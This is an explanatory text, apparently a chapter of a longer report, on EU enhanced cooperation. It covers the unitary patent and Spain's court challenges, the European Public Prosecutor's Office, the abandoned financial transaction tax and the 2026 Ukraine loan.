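The participants adopted two regulations on 17 December 2012, four months before the judgment. One creates the unitary patent and the other sets its language rules. Spain challenged both, this time without Italy, in Cases C-146/13 and C-147/13. The Court dismissed both actions in May 2015.

Spain argued that the language rules discriminated against people who use languages other than the EPO's. According to EU Law Analysis, a legal blog, the Court accepted that the rules treated languages unequally, but held that EU law does not require all official languages to have equal status for every purpose. The Court found that lower costs could justify the difference, that using the EPO's existing languages was appropriate, and that the regulation was proportionate because it gave other applicants enough help.

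Spain objected to the main regulation, arguing that the patent depended on decisions of the EPO, which escaped judicial review. It also argued that the protection was not truly uniform because national law still governed some questions, and that the regulation let member states, acting together at the EPO, settle matters such as renewal fees that needed common EU rules. Spain also repeated its 2011 accusation that the participants were misusing enhanced cooperation. The Court rejected all these arguments.

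EU Law Analysis considered part of the Court's reasoning circular. The Court stressed the patent's uniformity when it defended the legal basis for creating it. Yet it allowed member states to carry out the regulation because this did not require uniform conditions, although those states would have to agree on a single set of rules. The blog also criticised the Court for avoiding the question of whether judges should be able to review the EPO. It concluded that the Court seemed to want to approve the system whatever the arguments against it.

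Spain also missed an opportunity in its second case. The 2013 judgment had left open whether the language rules distorted competition between member states, and the law-journal commentary had recommended challenging the final regulations. But as EU Law Analysis notes, Spain did not argue that the regulations broke the substantive conditions for enhanced cooperation, so the Court barely discussed those conditions.

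### Italy joins, and the system starts

Italy decided to take part after Spain's court challenges failed, as *A guide to the UPC and the UP*, a handbook by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes. It had already signed a separate agreement on a new patent court, and on 30 September 2015 it joined the patent rules too. It had to accept the language rules that it had fought in court. Spain is still outside, as is Croatia, which joined the Union in 2013, after the others had adopted the regulations.

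The unitary patent could not start until enough governments had ratified the agreement on the Unified Patent Court, which hears disputes about the patent. The agreement originally required thirteen ratifications, including those of France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom ratified in 2018 but withdrew in July 2020 after leaving the EU, as the EPO records. The system started on 1 June 2023 with 17 states, and Romania became the eighteenth in September 2024.

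More than twelve years passed between the authorisation and the first unitary patent. Spain's last challenge failed after four years. The rest of the delay arose mainly because some of the states that wanted the patent had not completed the steps needed to set up the court.

### In the patent rules but outside the court

A state can take part in the patent rules without unitary patents covering its territory. The rules are EU law, but the court agreement is an ordinary international treaty, and each government decides whether to sign and ratify it. The Spanish law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2024) explains that the main regulation gives a unitary patent effect only in participating states where the new court has exclusive jurisdiction.

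Harris and Cerulli Irelli (2025), in *The Unified Patent Court 2025*, list the states that have ratified and those that have only signed. Together with the list of participants in the patent rules, this gives four groups:

| States | Take part in the patent rules | Court agreement | New unitary patents apply there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 states, including Germany, France, Italy and Romania | Yes | Ratified | Yes |
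| Cyprus, Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Slovakia | Yes | Signed only | No |
| Poland | Yes | Not signed | No |
| Spain, Croatia | No | Not signed | No |

Poland had a vote on the regulations and has a seat on the committee of participating states that sets the patent's renewal fees, yet unitary patents have no effect on Polish territory. Spain spent four years in litigation and can attend that committee only as an observer. A government that mainly wants to keep the patent out of its own country can do so more easily by joining the cooperation and not ratifying the court agreement than by staying out.

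Spain argued in its second challenge that an EU regulation should not depend on the ratification of a separate treaty. The Court accepted this dependence because it affected only a few of the regulation's provisions. EU Law Analysis objected that those provisions are the ones that make the patent uniform.

According to the EPO's *When was the Unitary Patent system launched?*, a unitary patent covers only the states where the court agreement is in force on the day the EPO registers its unitary effect. A patent registered in October 2024 therefore covers Romania, but one registered that July does not. If Ireland ratifies next year, existing unitary patents will not extend there.

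The unitary patent covers 18 states with about 317 million inhabitants. Adding the other seven participants would raise the figure to 397 million, and adding Spain and Croatia as well would raise it to 450 million. The EPO, which runs the system, wants all EU states to join.

Use of the new patent has grown. In 2023, owners requested unitary effect for 17.5% of the European patents that the EPO granted. By late August 2026 the share for the year so far was 30.8%, according to Barker Brettell's *Three years of the Unitary Patent and Unified Patent Court* (2026), an analysis by a firm of patent attorneys. Owners had made more than 103,000 requests since the system began.

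European owners use the unitary patent most, requesting unitary effect for 40% of their newly granted patents in 2025, compared with 19.7% for American owners and 9.8% for Japanese ones. Barker Brettell suggests that some large companies may be waiting for more case law before they commit more of their patents. They may also be reluctant to risk losing protection in every covered country through a single legal action.

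### What Spanish firms can and cannot obtain

Spanish firms can obtain unitary patents because the Council, in authorising the cooperation, promised equal access to businesses from non-participating states. CSIC (2026), Spain's national research council, reports that Spanish owners made 580 requests for unitary patents in 2025, covering 56.1% of the European patents granted to them that year. The share for owners in the EU as a whole was 40.7%.

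The pump maker in Valencia can still use the cheaper route to protection in Germany or France, despite Spain's refusal to join. It can file its application in Spanish and, as a small company, claim €500 towards the cost of translation. But it cannot use a unitary patent to stop a competitor from selling a copy in Spain. For that it needs a Spanish national patent or the Spanish part of a European patent, with separate fees and formalities. As a rough guide to the expense, the EPO estimates that adding protection in the United Kingdom, which is also outside the system, raises the ten-year cost from €7,388 to €8,725.

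The firm also faces other companies' unitary patents when it exports. If its pump infringes one, the Unified Patent Court can order the firm to stop selling it in all 18 states, although the firm's government had no vote on the patent rules. Unitary patents cannot be enforced in Spain, so Spain has protected its home market from them.

It is less certain that Spain has kept the new patent court away from its market. Dyson, the appliance maker, sued the Hong Kong company Dreame International over haircare products sold through websites in Germany and Spain (Wolters Kluwer, *The UPC's first CJEU referral*). On 6 March 2026 the patent court's Court of Appeal suspended the part of the case that concerned Spain and asked the EU Court of Justice how far its jurisdiction extends. *UPC Court of Appeal refers long-arm jurisdiction issue to the CJEU* (Klos, 2026) reports that this was the patent court's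 first such request. If the EU Court of Justice decides that the patent court can rule on sales in Spain, companies there could face orders from a court that their government chose not to join, at least in some disputes over conventional European patents.

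## The European Public Prosecutor's Office: authorisation without a Council vote

The states that wanted the unitary patent needed a Council vote before they could go ahead. The treaty requires no such vote for the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO). In April 2017, sixteen states authorised themselves to create it by giving notice under Article 86 TFEU. Twenty-five states now take part. The EPPO's cases often extend into countries where it has no powers, so non-participating states affect its work more directly than Sweden affects the divorce rules.

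### What the Office does

The Office investigates crimes against the EU budget and prosecutes them in national courts, because the Union has no criminal court. The main offences are fraud with EU grants or customs duties, corruption involving EU money, laundering of the proceeds, and VAT fraud that involves at least two member states and costs at least €10 million. Before the Office began work in 2021, only national prosecutors could bring such cases. OLAF, the Union's anti-fraud office, could carry out administrative investigations but not charge anyone. According to the *Council Regulation implementing enhanced cooperation on the establishment of the European Public* (2017), national authorities did not always investigate and prosecute these offences sufficiently.

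Suppose a Slovak construction company receives €5 million in EU money to repair a road and bills for work it never did. It moves part of the money to Vienna and the rest to Copenhagen. A European Delegated Prosecutor in Slovakia can open the case. This prosecutor still belongs to the Slovak prosecution service, but acts only for the Office in such cases and takes instructions from its headquarters in Luxembourg. A panel of prosecutors there, called a Permanent Chamber, decides whether to bring charges. If it brings charges, the delegated prosecutor argues the case in a Slovak court, mostly under Slovak procedure, and handles any appeals.

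The Slovak prosecutor assigns the search of the company's premises in Vienna to an Austrian colleague in the same Office. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that judges in the assisting country may review how the authorities carry out such a measure, but not whether the investigation justifies it. Denmark does not take part in the Office, so the prosecutor has to ask the Danish authorities for help with the money in Copenhagen.

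### Fourteen parliamentary chambers object

Governments are reluctant to share the power to decide whom to prosecute, and the suspects in these cases can include their own ministers and officials. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary refused to join for years, citing sovereignty, the constitutional order and the fact that other countries had stayed outside, according to Telex's *Hungary joins European Public Prosecutor's Office* (2026).

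The Commission proposed the Office on 17 July 2013, and national parliaments were the first to resist. They can object to a proposal on grounds of subsidiarity, the principle that the Union should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Each parliament has two votes, one for each chamber if it has two. In criminal justice, the Commission must review its proposal if objections reach a quarter of all votes (14 of 56 at the time), a procedure known as a yellow card.

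Wolfstädter and Kreilinger (2017), in *European integration via flexibility tools*, count objections from 14 of the Union's 41 parliamentary chambers, in 11 member states. These carried 18 votes, well above the yellow-card threshold. The Commission reviewed the proposal and kept it, as the procedure allowed.

Some chambers opposed the Office outright and used subsidiarity as a pretext. Others wanted an Office but worried that the Commission would control it, and a third group complained that the proposal was not ambitious enough. A single compromise was unlikely to satisfy them all, but it could win over some.

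The Commission had wanted a single European prosecutor to head the Office, with exclusive responsibility for these crimes. In March 2014 the Greek presidency of the Council began revising the draft in light of the parliaments' objections. According to a Council background note, the new version gave the Office a collegial structure and let national prosecutors share responsibility for investigating the crimes. Under the final regulation, each participating state has a prosecutor in the Office's governing College. National authorities can also investigate these crimes, but the Office may take over a case.

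### How Article 86 works

Article 86 requires the Council to adopt the regulation unanimously, with the Parliament's consent. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) then sets out what happens if the governments cannot agree:

1. At least nine states may ask for the draft to go to the European Council, where the heads of state or government meet.
2. The Council suspends its own work on the draft.
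3. The leaders discuss it. If they reach a consensus within four months of the suspension, they send the draft back to the Council for adoption.
4. If they disagree, at least nine states that still want the Office may notify the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, within the same four months. The treaty then treats the authorisation as granted.

The four months are a deadline, so the willing states can give notice the day after the leaders disagree. The article does not specify what happens if the leaders are still talking when the four months end, or if the willing states miss the deadline.

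This procedure replaces only the authorising decision, and the participants still have to adopt the rules.

| Requirement | Ordinary route | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| States willing to take part | At least 9 | At least 9 |
| Commission proposal to authorise | Required | Not required |
| Parliament's consent to authorise | Required | Not required |
| Council finding of last resort | Required | Not required |
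| Votes needed to authorise | Qualified majority of all member states | None |
| Adoption of the rules | Depends on the subject | Unanimity among participants, with Parliament's consent |

Under Article 86, nine willing states can proceed without votes from the others. The nine smallest states, with less than 5% of the Union's population, could do so even if all the others objected.

Leaders in the European Council need a consensus only to send the draft back to all the governments. If they disagree, the smaller group can go ahead, so a leader cannot stop the Office by holding out at the summit. *The European Public Prosecutors Office* (2014), a book published during the negotiations, wrongly described enhanced cooperation on the Office as needing a consensus in the European Council.

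Objectors also have no authorising decision to challenge in court, unlike Spain and Italy in the patent case. They would probably have to wait and challenge the final regulation. The Court could presumably still check whether the regulation met the general conditions for enhanced cooperation, because those conditions apply under Article 86 once the authorisation takes effect.

*Enhancing 'Enhanced Cooperation'* (Gerards and Wessels, 2019) calls the procedure a "one-time-only, short-track" version of enhanced cooperation. Participants can use it only to set up this Office, on the basis of the failed draft. Articles 82 and 83 TFEU, on criminal procedure and the definition of serious crimes, let a single government suspend a draft directive that it thinks would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system. If the European Council then fails to agree, at least nine other states can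 go ahead with the same automatic authorisation.

The states outside also keep a veto over widening the Office's remit, even though a group of nine can create the Office without their consent. Article 86 allows the Office to take on other serious cross-border crimes only if the European Council agrees unanimously, and it makes no exception for leaders of non-participating states. In 2018 the Commission suggested adding cross-border terrorism, but the European Council has not adopted the extension.

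### From deadlock to authorisation in eight weeks

By late 2016, governments had been negotiating for more than three years. On 8 December, the Slovak presidency of the Council proposed a compromise text. Most delegations strongly supported it, but Sweden announced that it would not take part in adopting the regulation in any event, according to the European Council's *Draft Regulation on the European Public Prosecutor's Office* (2017), which contains the supporters' letter to the European Council's president. Other delegations wanted more work on the text.

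After further talks, the Council recorded on 7 February 2017 that it lacked unanimity. Seventeen states asked for the referral a week later, and the leaders noted their disagreement on 9 March. On 3 April sixteen states gave notice: Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. The authorisation took effect that day, just under eight weeks after the Council recorded the deadlock.

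The same stage had taken four months for the patent, about six months for couples' property and more than two years for divorce. Under the ordinary route, the sixteen states would also have needed votes from other governments. They were just enough to meet the requirement of 55% of the then 28 member states, but they had only about 56% of the population, well short of the required 65%. Some of the other governments might have voted to let them proceed, but Article 86 made those votes unnecessary.

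Latvia, Estonia, Austria and Italy joined between April and June, which brought the group to 20. The participants agreed on the text in June and adopted it as Regulation 2017/1939 on 12 October 2017. They then had to appoint prosecutors, adapt national laws and set up a case management system. The Office started work on 1 June 2021.

Nearly eight years passed between the Commission's proposal and the first investigations, and the automatic authorisation probably shortened this by a few months at most. It may have mattered more as a background threat. The 2014 book reports that the Commission and the Parliament already assumed the Office would come about through enhanced cooperation, so a government that opposed it could not expect its veto to stop the others for good.

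Even so, the supporters spent years on concessions that the treaty did not require. They probably did so partly because a prosecution service becomes more useful as it covers more territory, so each extra participant was worth some compromise. Any hesitant government that joined would also have a veto over the final text. France, Romania, Slovenia, Cyprus and Czechia all took part from the start, although at least one chamber of each country's parliament had objected in 2013.

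### How the group grew to 25

| When | States that joined | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2017 | The sixteen that gave notice | 16 |
| April to June 2017 | Latvia, Estonia, Austria, Italy | 20 |
| August 2018 | Netherlands, Malta | 22 |
| 2024 | Poland, Sweden | 24 |
| August 2026 | Hungary | 25 |

In 2016 Sweden ruled out taking part under any circumstances, but it joined less than eight years later. Of the eleven countries whose parliaments objected in 2013, nine are now in the Office. The other two are Ireland and the United Kingdom, which has left the Union.

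Hungary joined after a change of government. Péter Magyar, who succeeded Orbán as prime minister in 2026, submitted the request in late May, and the Commission confirmed Hungary's participation on 10 July. The other participants did not have to vote on it. Telex reports that on the same visit to Brussels, Magyar and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed to release €16.4 billion in frozen EU funds. Joining the Office was not officially a condition, but it probably helped.

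Hungary has been a participating state since 2 August, but the Office cannot operate there yet. According to EPPO's *Hungary* page, the Office will become operational there on the twentieth day after a Hungarian European Prosecutor is appointed. Hungary has to propose three candidates for the post, and the Council chooses one. Hungary must also nominate the delegated prosecutors who will handle cases in the country, and it may need to change its laws.

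Haász (2026), in *Jövő nyárig megnyílik az Európai Ügyészség magyar irodája*, reported in September that a Hungarian office with ten prosecutors would open by the following summer. A month later Sereg (2026), in *Tizenegy magyar európai ügyészt keresnek, akiket a kormány sem utasíthat*, gave the number as eleven and expected that from the spring they could examine older corruption cases. At the Hungarian government's request, the Office will be able to investigate crimes committed since 1 June 2021, when it began work elsewhere. Suspects in Hungary will therefore not benefit permanently from the Orbán government's decision to stay out, though investigators may have lost some evidence during the five-year delay.

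Hungary's entry also turned the regulation from an act of enhanced cooperation into an ordinary part of EU law, because all member states without a treaty exemption take part (Wahl 2026, *Hungary joins EPPO*). Future member states will now have to accept the Office. Denmark and Ireland remain outside under their exemptions from EU justice policy.

### The caseload

At the end of 2025 the Office had 3,602 active investigations, with estimated damage of €67.27 billion, according to EPPO's *2025 Annual Report*. The number of cases had risen by 35% in a year and the estimated damage had almost tripled, as Agence Europe's *European Public Prosecutor’s Office was investigating fraud worth €67 billion* (2026) reported. Only 981 of the investigations involved VAT and customs fraud, but they accounted for about two thirds of the estimated damage.

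These are estimates for cases still open, and they include losses to national budgets as well as the EU's. They do not show how much money courts have found to be missing or how much the authorities will recover. In the last two years, the EPPO's conviction rate was close to 95%, which suggests that it brings well-prepared cases to court. The rate does not reflect how many investigations the Office closes without charges or how many crimes it misses.

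The figures are nevertheless large for an institution that several governments considered unnecessary. Some of the growth probably comes from better detection and from Poland and Sweden joining, rather than from more crime. The Office expects the numbers to keep rising.

### When the money goes to Copenhagen

About 27% of the Office's investigations involve acts or damage in more than one country. Some of those countries don't participate in the Office, but their banks, companies or residents can still be involved in the crimes. The Office can investigate the Slovak road contractor because at least part of the offence took place in a participating state. But it cannot order a Danish bank to hand over records or send its own prosecutors to search an apartment in Copenhagen.

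Gerards and Wessels see a clear danger that outsiders will free-ride on the Office. All member states share the EU budget, so they all gain when prosecutors deter fraud against it, but the participating states bear most of the Office's cost. A government can also receive EU money while keeping the Office away from the officials who spend it. Hungary was in that position for five years. National prosecutors could still pursue such fraud, and OLAF could investigate, but neither could replace an independent prosecutor if the national authorities were unwilling to act.

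A prosecutor who cannot get bank records from an uncooperative country may have to drop the case. The divorce rules created no comparable problem, because a German court can apply them without Sweden's help.

Poland showed how this could happen while it was outside the Office. In February 2022 Laura Codruța Kövesi, then European Chief Prosecutor, formally complained to the Commission that the Polish authorities were systematically refusing to cooperate with the Office's investigations. The authorities maintained that national law did not recognise the Office as entitled to request cooperation, and that parliament would have to amend the law first. The problem became much easier to solve after Poland changed its government in late 2023 and joined the Office a few months later.

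The regulation provides for such a dispute. Article 105 requires the participating states to notify the EPPO as a competent authority under existing EU laws on judicial cooperation, so that it can use those laws in dealing with the states outside. Its weakness is that the participants make the notification, but the EPPO's requests go to governments that the regulation does not bind. Those governments have a treaty duty of sincere cooperation and must not impede an enhanced cooperation, but these broad duties are slower to enforce than an order to a colleague in the same Office.

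Where a state accepts its requests, the Office has several ways to obtain evidence and suspects:

- A European Investigation Order asks another member state to gather evidence. The receiving authority normally has 30 days to decide whether to recognise the order and another 90 to carry it out. Denmark does not take part in this scheme.
- Mutual legal assistance, an older system based on international conventions, works with Denmark and with many countries outside the Union. It is usually slower and leaves the receiving state more room to refuse.
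- A European arrest warrant asks another member state to surrender a suspect. It covers Denmark and Ireland too.

The Office can also ask Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together, to pass on its requests and help carry them out. It may appoint contact points in countries that have not joined and conclude working arrangements with their authorities, as it did with Hungary's prosecution service in 2021. These arrangements can cover liaison officers and the exchange of strategic information. But they are not legally binding and cannot serve as the legal basis for exchanging personal data, and prosecutors need such data in almost any case.

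If no agreement with a country outside the Union covers the Office, delegated prosecutors can request evidence there using their powers as national prosecutors. The Slovak prosecutor, for example, could ask for bank records under a treaty that Slovakia has signed. The prosecutor must tell the other country that the evidence is for the EPPO, and the country may then object.

In the recitals of its regulation, the Council of the European Union invites the Commission to propose further rules, if appropriate, on cooperation with the states outside the Office. These rules have become less necessary as more of those states have joined. Ireland expects to complete the legislation that would allow it to take part by 2027, according to its justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan. Denmark will find it harder to join. In a 2015 referendum, its voters refused to replace their country's exemption from EU justice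 policy with a right to join individual laws, and without such a change Denmark cannot enter the Office even if its government wants to.

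## The financial transaction tax: authorised but not adopted

Unlike the divorce rules, the unitary patent and the European Public Prosecutor's Office, the financial transaction tax never took effect. In January 2013 the Council authorised eleven states to introduce a common tax on trades in shares, bonds and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate). The eleven could not agree on the law, and in October 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

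### Why the whole Union could not agree

The European Commission first proposed the tax for all member states on 28 September 2011. Governments had spent heavily to rescue banks during the financial crisis, and its *Common Rules for a Financial Transaction Tax* (2011) argued that the financial sector should contribute to the cost. The Commission also wanted to discourage risky trading and to prevent different national taxes from distorting competition. It expected the tax to raise €57 billion a year, according to its *Enhanced Cooperation On Financial Transaction Tax* (2012).

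A country that taxes financial trades on its own risks losing them, because traders can easily do business elsewhere. The Commission cited Sweden's experience as evidence that a broad national tax was hardly possible. A tax across the whole Union would be harder to avoid, but EU tax law requires unanimity.

After nine months of talks, finance ministers established in June 2012 that the tax did not have unanimous support. On 10 July they confirmed that governments still disagreed about whether the Union needed such a tax, according to the *Council Decision of 22 January 2013 authorising enhanced cooperation* (2013). In the patent dispute, by contrast, Spain and Italy had objected to the language rules. Changing the rates or exemptions was unlikely to win over a government that rejected the tax in principle, so the Council could conclude fairly quickly that enhanced cooperation was a last resort.

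Belgium, Germany, Estonia, Greece, Spain, France, Italy, Austria, Portugal, Slovenia and Slovakia asked to go ahead that autumn. Together they produced two thirds of the Union's GDP. The Council authorised them on 22 January 2013. The Czech Republic, Luxembourg, Malta and the United Kingdom abstained, according to the Council of the EU's *Financial transaction tax* (2013). The other twelve states that had not asked to join the tax therefore helped to authorise it.

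### Taxing a bank in London

Three weeks later the Commission proposed a directive to implement the tax, which it wanted the participating states to apply from January 2014. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive implementing enhanced cooperation* (2013) set a minimum rate of 0.1% of the price for shares and bonds. For derivatives the minimum was 0.01% of the notional amount, the sum on which the contract's payments are calculated. Each financial institution in a trade would pay the tax separately. The tax would not apply to ordinary loans, insurance, immediate currency exchanges or the first issue of shares and bonds.

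If the tax had covered only banks in the eleven states, competitors in London could have offered the same trades untaxed. The proposal therefore treated a bank elsewhere as established in a participating state if it traded with someone based there. This rule, which lawyers called the counterparty principle, was already in the 2011 plan. The participating states had asked for stronger protection against avoidance, so the Commission added the issuance principle, under which a trade was taxable if a company or government in a participating state had issued the security.

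Suppose a London bank buys €10 million of shares in a British company from a Frankfurt bank. The Frankfurt bank owes Germany 0.1% of the price, or €10,000. Under the counterparty principle the London bank also counts as established in Germany, so it owes Germany another €10,000. The United Kingdom receives nothing from the tax, although the buyer and the company are both British.

The table shows the tax on €10 million of shares at the minimum rate if the London banks trade on their own account and have no branches in the participating states.

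| Buyer and seller | Issuer of the shares | Total tax | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| London bank and Frankfurt bank | British company | €20,000 | Germany |
| London bank and Frankfurt bank | French company | €20,000 | Germany |
| Two London banks | French company | €20,000 | France |
| Two London banks | British company | None | None |

Germany would collect the tax on the French shares in the second row because the proposed directive ranked the counterparty's location above the issuer's. If the London and Frankfurt banks instead agreed a derivative with a notional amount of €100 million, each would again owe €10,000.

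Germany would also have had ways to collect the money. If the London bank had not paid on time, the Frankfurt bank would have become liable for the London bank's share. Existing EU laws on tax cooperation would have required the British authorities to help Germany recover the debt.

A bank could escape the tax by proving that a trade had no real economic link to any participating state. Otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Financial Transaction Tax through Enhanced Cooperation* (2013), the bank would have to give up its clients in the eleven states and stop trading products issued there to escape the tax. The Commission compared the tax to VAT, which a Belgian pays at the Belgian rate when buying software online from an American company.

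That comparison fits a London bank dealing with a customer in Frankfurt better than it fits two London banks trading French shares with each other. But the Commission pointed out that many national taxes on financial trades already depended on where the security was issued.

Englisch, Vella and Yevgenyeva (2013), in *The Financial Transaction Tax Proposal Under the Enhanced Cooperation Procedure*, accepted that the issuance principle would stop German and French banks from avoiding the tax by trading through British subsidiaries. But the principle would also tax a British pension fund that bought German bonds from an American bank, even if neither was trying to avoid the tax. They considered this equivalent to introducing a new tax. A British and an American bank could still avoid the tax by using a privately negotiated derivative, which the principle did not cover, to get the same economic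 result as a sale of German shares.

The tax would have affected outsiders more directly than the earlier cases did. Two British banks could have owed tax to France on a trade they made entirely in London. In the earlier cases, Swedish courts never had to apply the common divorce rules, and a Spanish company can avoid infringing unitary patents by selling only in Spain.

### The United Kingdom's early challenge

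In Case C-209/13, brought in 2013, the United Kingdom asked the Court of Justice to annul the authorising decision. It argued that the tax would have effects outside the participating states, breaching their duty to respect the rights of non-participating states. It also argued that British authorities would bear costs in helping to collect the tax, although Article 332 TFEU normally makes participating states pay for their own cooperation.

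The British government accepted that its case might be premature, according to Wired-Gov's *CJEU rules on UK appeal against draft plans for FTT* (2014), which reproduces the Court's press release. It sued as a precaution because governments normally have only two months to challenge an EU act. If Britain had waited and the Court had later decided that the authorisation itself caused the harm, the deadline for challenging it would have passed.

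The Court dismissed the action on 30 April 2014. The authorising decision allowed eleven states to cooperate but contained no rules on the tax or the cost of collecting it. The counterparty and issuance principles appeared only in the Commission's proposals, so the Court never ruled on whether a participating state could lawfully tax the London bank.

The Court did confirm, in a passage quoted by the think tank Open Europe (2014), that a later challenge to the implementing act would be a separate matter. This gave the British government the assurance it said it had wanted. In the patent case, too, the Court had declined to judge rules that the participants had not yet adopted.

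An outsider that expects harm from the content of the rules therefore has to wait until the participants adopt them before challenging them. By then the participants have made their compromises and may be unwilling to reopen them. Under Article 278 TFEU, a lawsuit does not suspend the law unless the Court orders a suspension. The Court gave its final ruling on Spain's challenge to the patent regulations more than two years after the participants adopted them. A similar delay over the tax could have left London banks paying it for years before they learned whether it was lawful.

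The wait has a good reason, since the Court would otherwise have to judge a tax before anyone knew its final design. The United Kingdom lost little by waiting in this case, but only because the participants failed to agree.

The outsiders' legal objections carried more weight inside the Council. After governments raised concerns at a meeting in April 2013, the eleven participating states asked the Council's lawyers for an opinion, according to *EU*, an International Tax Review briefing on the tax. In September the lawyers concluded that the counterparty principle exceeded the participants' jurisdiction under international law, infringed the outsiders' powers of taxation and discriminated against them.

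The opinion covered only that principle and was not binding. The Commission replied that the tax was "legally sound" (Tax Journal, *EU legal opinion against financial transaction tax*, 2013). Even so, The Irish Times expected the opinion to hasten moves towards a narrower tax (*Legal adviser outlines barriers to financial transaction levy*). Seven months before the United Kingdom lost its case, the participants already had reason to fear that the Court would annul their directive if they kept the principle.

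### Eleven vetoes instead of twenty-seven

The authorisation removed the non-participating states' vetoes, but each of the eleven participants still had one. The eleven had agreed to base the tax on the Commission's 2011 proposal but had not settled the details, whereas the participants in the couples' property rules had largely settled theirs before authorisation.

One dispute was over which state would receive the revenue. Under the proposal, Germany would receive all €20,000 when the London bank buys French shares from the Frankfurt bank. If the issuer's location came first, France would receive it. States with large banks would tend to prefer the proposal's order, while states with many large listed companies would gain from putting the issuer's location first. A small state with few of either could expect little revenue under any version.

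Parltrack records that the Council presidency suggested three ways to divide the revenue, but the governments could not agree on any of them. At that stage they still hoped to introduce a first phase of the tax in January 2016.

Some governments also had national taxes to consider. France had taxed certain financial trades since August 2012, and Spain, Italy and Portugal had announced plans for taxes with different rates and scope. The proposed directive would have required participants to give up such taxes. France would have replaced a tax it could change alone with one whose common rules it could change only if every other participant agreed.

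The participants also faced a difficulty over the reach of the tax. Keeping the counterparty principle would make it harder for banks to move trades to London and so better protect the participants' own financial centres, but it would also invite a lawsuit and raise the risk of losing in court. The European Parliament, which had only an advisory role, voted by 522 to 141 in July 2013 for an opinion that would have extended the tax to immediate currency exchanges.

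Estonia withdrew in March 2016, according to Baert's *Financial transaction tax (FTT)*, the European Parliament's summary of the file. It could leave because the participants had not yet adopted common rules. Its departure removed one veto and left ten states, one more than the minimum for enhanced cooperation. They kept meeting but could not agree.

If the participants had switched to majority voting under Article 333 TFEU, seven of the original eleven could have adopted the directive, provided they represented at least 65% of the group's population. But all of them had to agree to the switch, and a government that expected to lose revenue had little reason to give up its veto.

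The tax shows that states can share an aim, and even obtain permission to pursue it without the objectors, but still disagree too much to write a law. With the governments that opposed any common tax left out, the remaining states agreed on the principle but still disagreed about who would collect the revenue and how far the tax should reach. Those questions were harder to settle because the participants were also competing with one another for money and financial business.

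### The proposal's status in 2025 and 2026

By June 2023 the Commission considered the prospects of agreement "limited" and did not expect a deal soon, but it did not withdraw the proposal. Its plans for 2025 listed only two tax proposals for withdrawal, and the financial transaction tax was not one of them, according to EY (2025).

That changed on 21 October 2025, when the Commission published its work programme for 2026. Accountancy Europe's *Tax policy updates* (2025) lists the tax among four tax proposals that the Commission intended to withdraw. According to RegFollower (2025), the Commission planned to do so within six months, which meant by late April 2026. Agence Europe's *MEPs express frustration at European Commission’s withdrawal of five proposals* reported that in February members of the European Parliament told the tax commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, that the decision frustrated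 them.

A work programme only announces a withdrawal. The Commission completes it by publishing a notice in the Union's Official Journal, as it did for a list of other proposals on 6 October 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). It is unclear whether the Commission has published one for the financial transaction tax, because Baert's summary records only the intention to withdraw the proposal.

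The authorisation is a separate act, so withdrawing the proposal would not cancel it. EUR-Lex still lists the 2013 authorising decision as in force, and its text names all eleven original participants, including Estonia. The decision has no expiry date, so the Commission could in principle propose another directive under it. Until the participants adopt one, each can keep or introduce a national tax on financial trades.

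## The 2026 Ukraine loan: an outsider blocks a step that still needed everyone

The financial transaction tax failed because its participants could not agree. The 24 states behind a €90 billion loan to Ukraine did agree, and they were authorised to proceed within six weeks. But in February 2026 Hungary, which was not taking part, blocked all payments from the loan, and it kept the block in place for two months. It could do this because the EU budget guaranteed the loan, which required a change to the budget's rules that all 27 governments had to approve.

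### The bargain of December 2025

In late 2025 the Commission estimated that Ukraine would need €135.7 billion from abroad over the next two years. *EU Foreign Policy via Enhanced Cooperation* (Bissinger, Kreilinger and Lewander, 2026) describes a "reparations loan" as the most prominent idea for raising it. About €210 billion of frozen Russian central bank assets would have served as collateral, and Ukraine would have repaid the loan only if Russia paid reparations. Belgium, where the securities depository Euroclear holds most of the frozen assets, demanded unconditional guarantees from the other states. France worried about its credit rating, and Italy, Bulgaria and Malta joined Belgium in asking for a less risky option.

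At a summit that began on 18 December, the leaders decided to borrow on the capital markets instead. The European Council (2025) conclusions provide for a loan of €90 billion for 2026 and 2027, "backed by the EU budget headroom", meaning unused room in the EU budget. They add that using the budget as a guarantee will not affect the financial obligations of Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia. All 27 leaders agreed to this in the early hours of 19 December. According to Agence Europe's *Procedure leading to implementation of loan to Ukraine backed by EU budget*, the agreement had seemed impossible until the last hours of the summit and became possible once the leaders of those three countries approved it. A separate text, which only 25 leaders supported, says that Ukraine will repay the loan once it receives reparations.

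Here, the leaders used enhanced cooperation for an unusual purpose, to exempt Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia from the cost they would have shared under an ordinary EU loan. In return, the leaders expected the three countries not to obstruct the loan. The three were too few to block the loan regulation itself, because the Council can approve loans to countries outside the Union by qualified majority.

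### Four laws and one veto

The bargain needed an authorising decision, a regulation creating the loan and an amendment to the EU's long-term budget. The Council also amended the Ukraine Facility, an existing aid programme, so that part of the new money could pass through it.

| Act | Treaty basis | Votes required in the Council | Adopted in 2026 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising decision | Article 329 TFEU | Qualified majority of the 27 | 29 January | Hungary expected to abstain |
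| Loan regulation | Article 212 TFEU | Qualified majority of the 24 | 24 February | Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia did not vote |
| Ukraine Facility amendment | Article 212 TFEU | Qualified majority of the 27 | 24 February | Hungary against |
| Long-term budget amendment | Article 312 TFEU | All 27 | 23 April | All in favour |

The authorisation took less time than in any earlier case. On 19 December the member states' ambassadors found that the Union as a whole could not provide the loan within a reasonable period. The 24 states sent their request the next day, and the Commission made its proposal on 23 December. The Parliament consented by 499 votes to 135 (European Parliament, *Enhanced cooperation on the establishment of a Loan for Ukraine*, 2026), and the Council adopted the decision eight days later.

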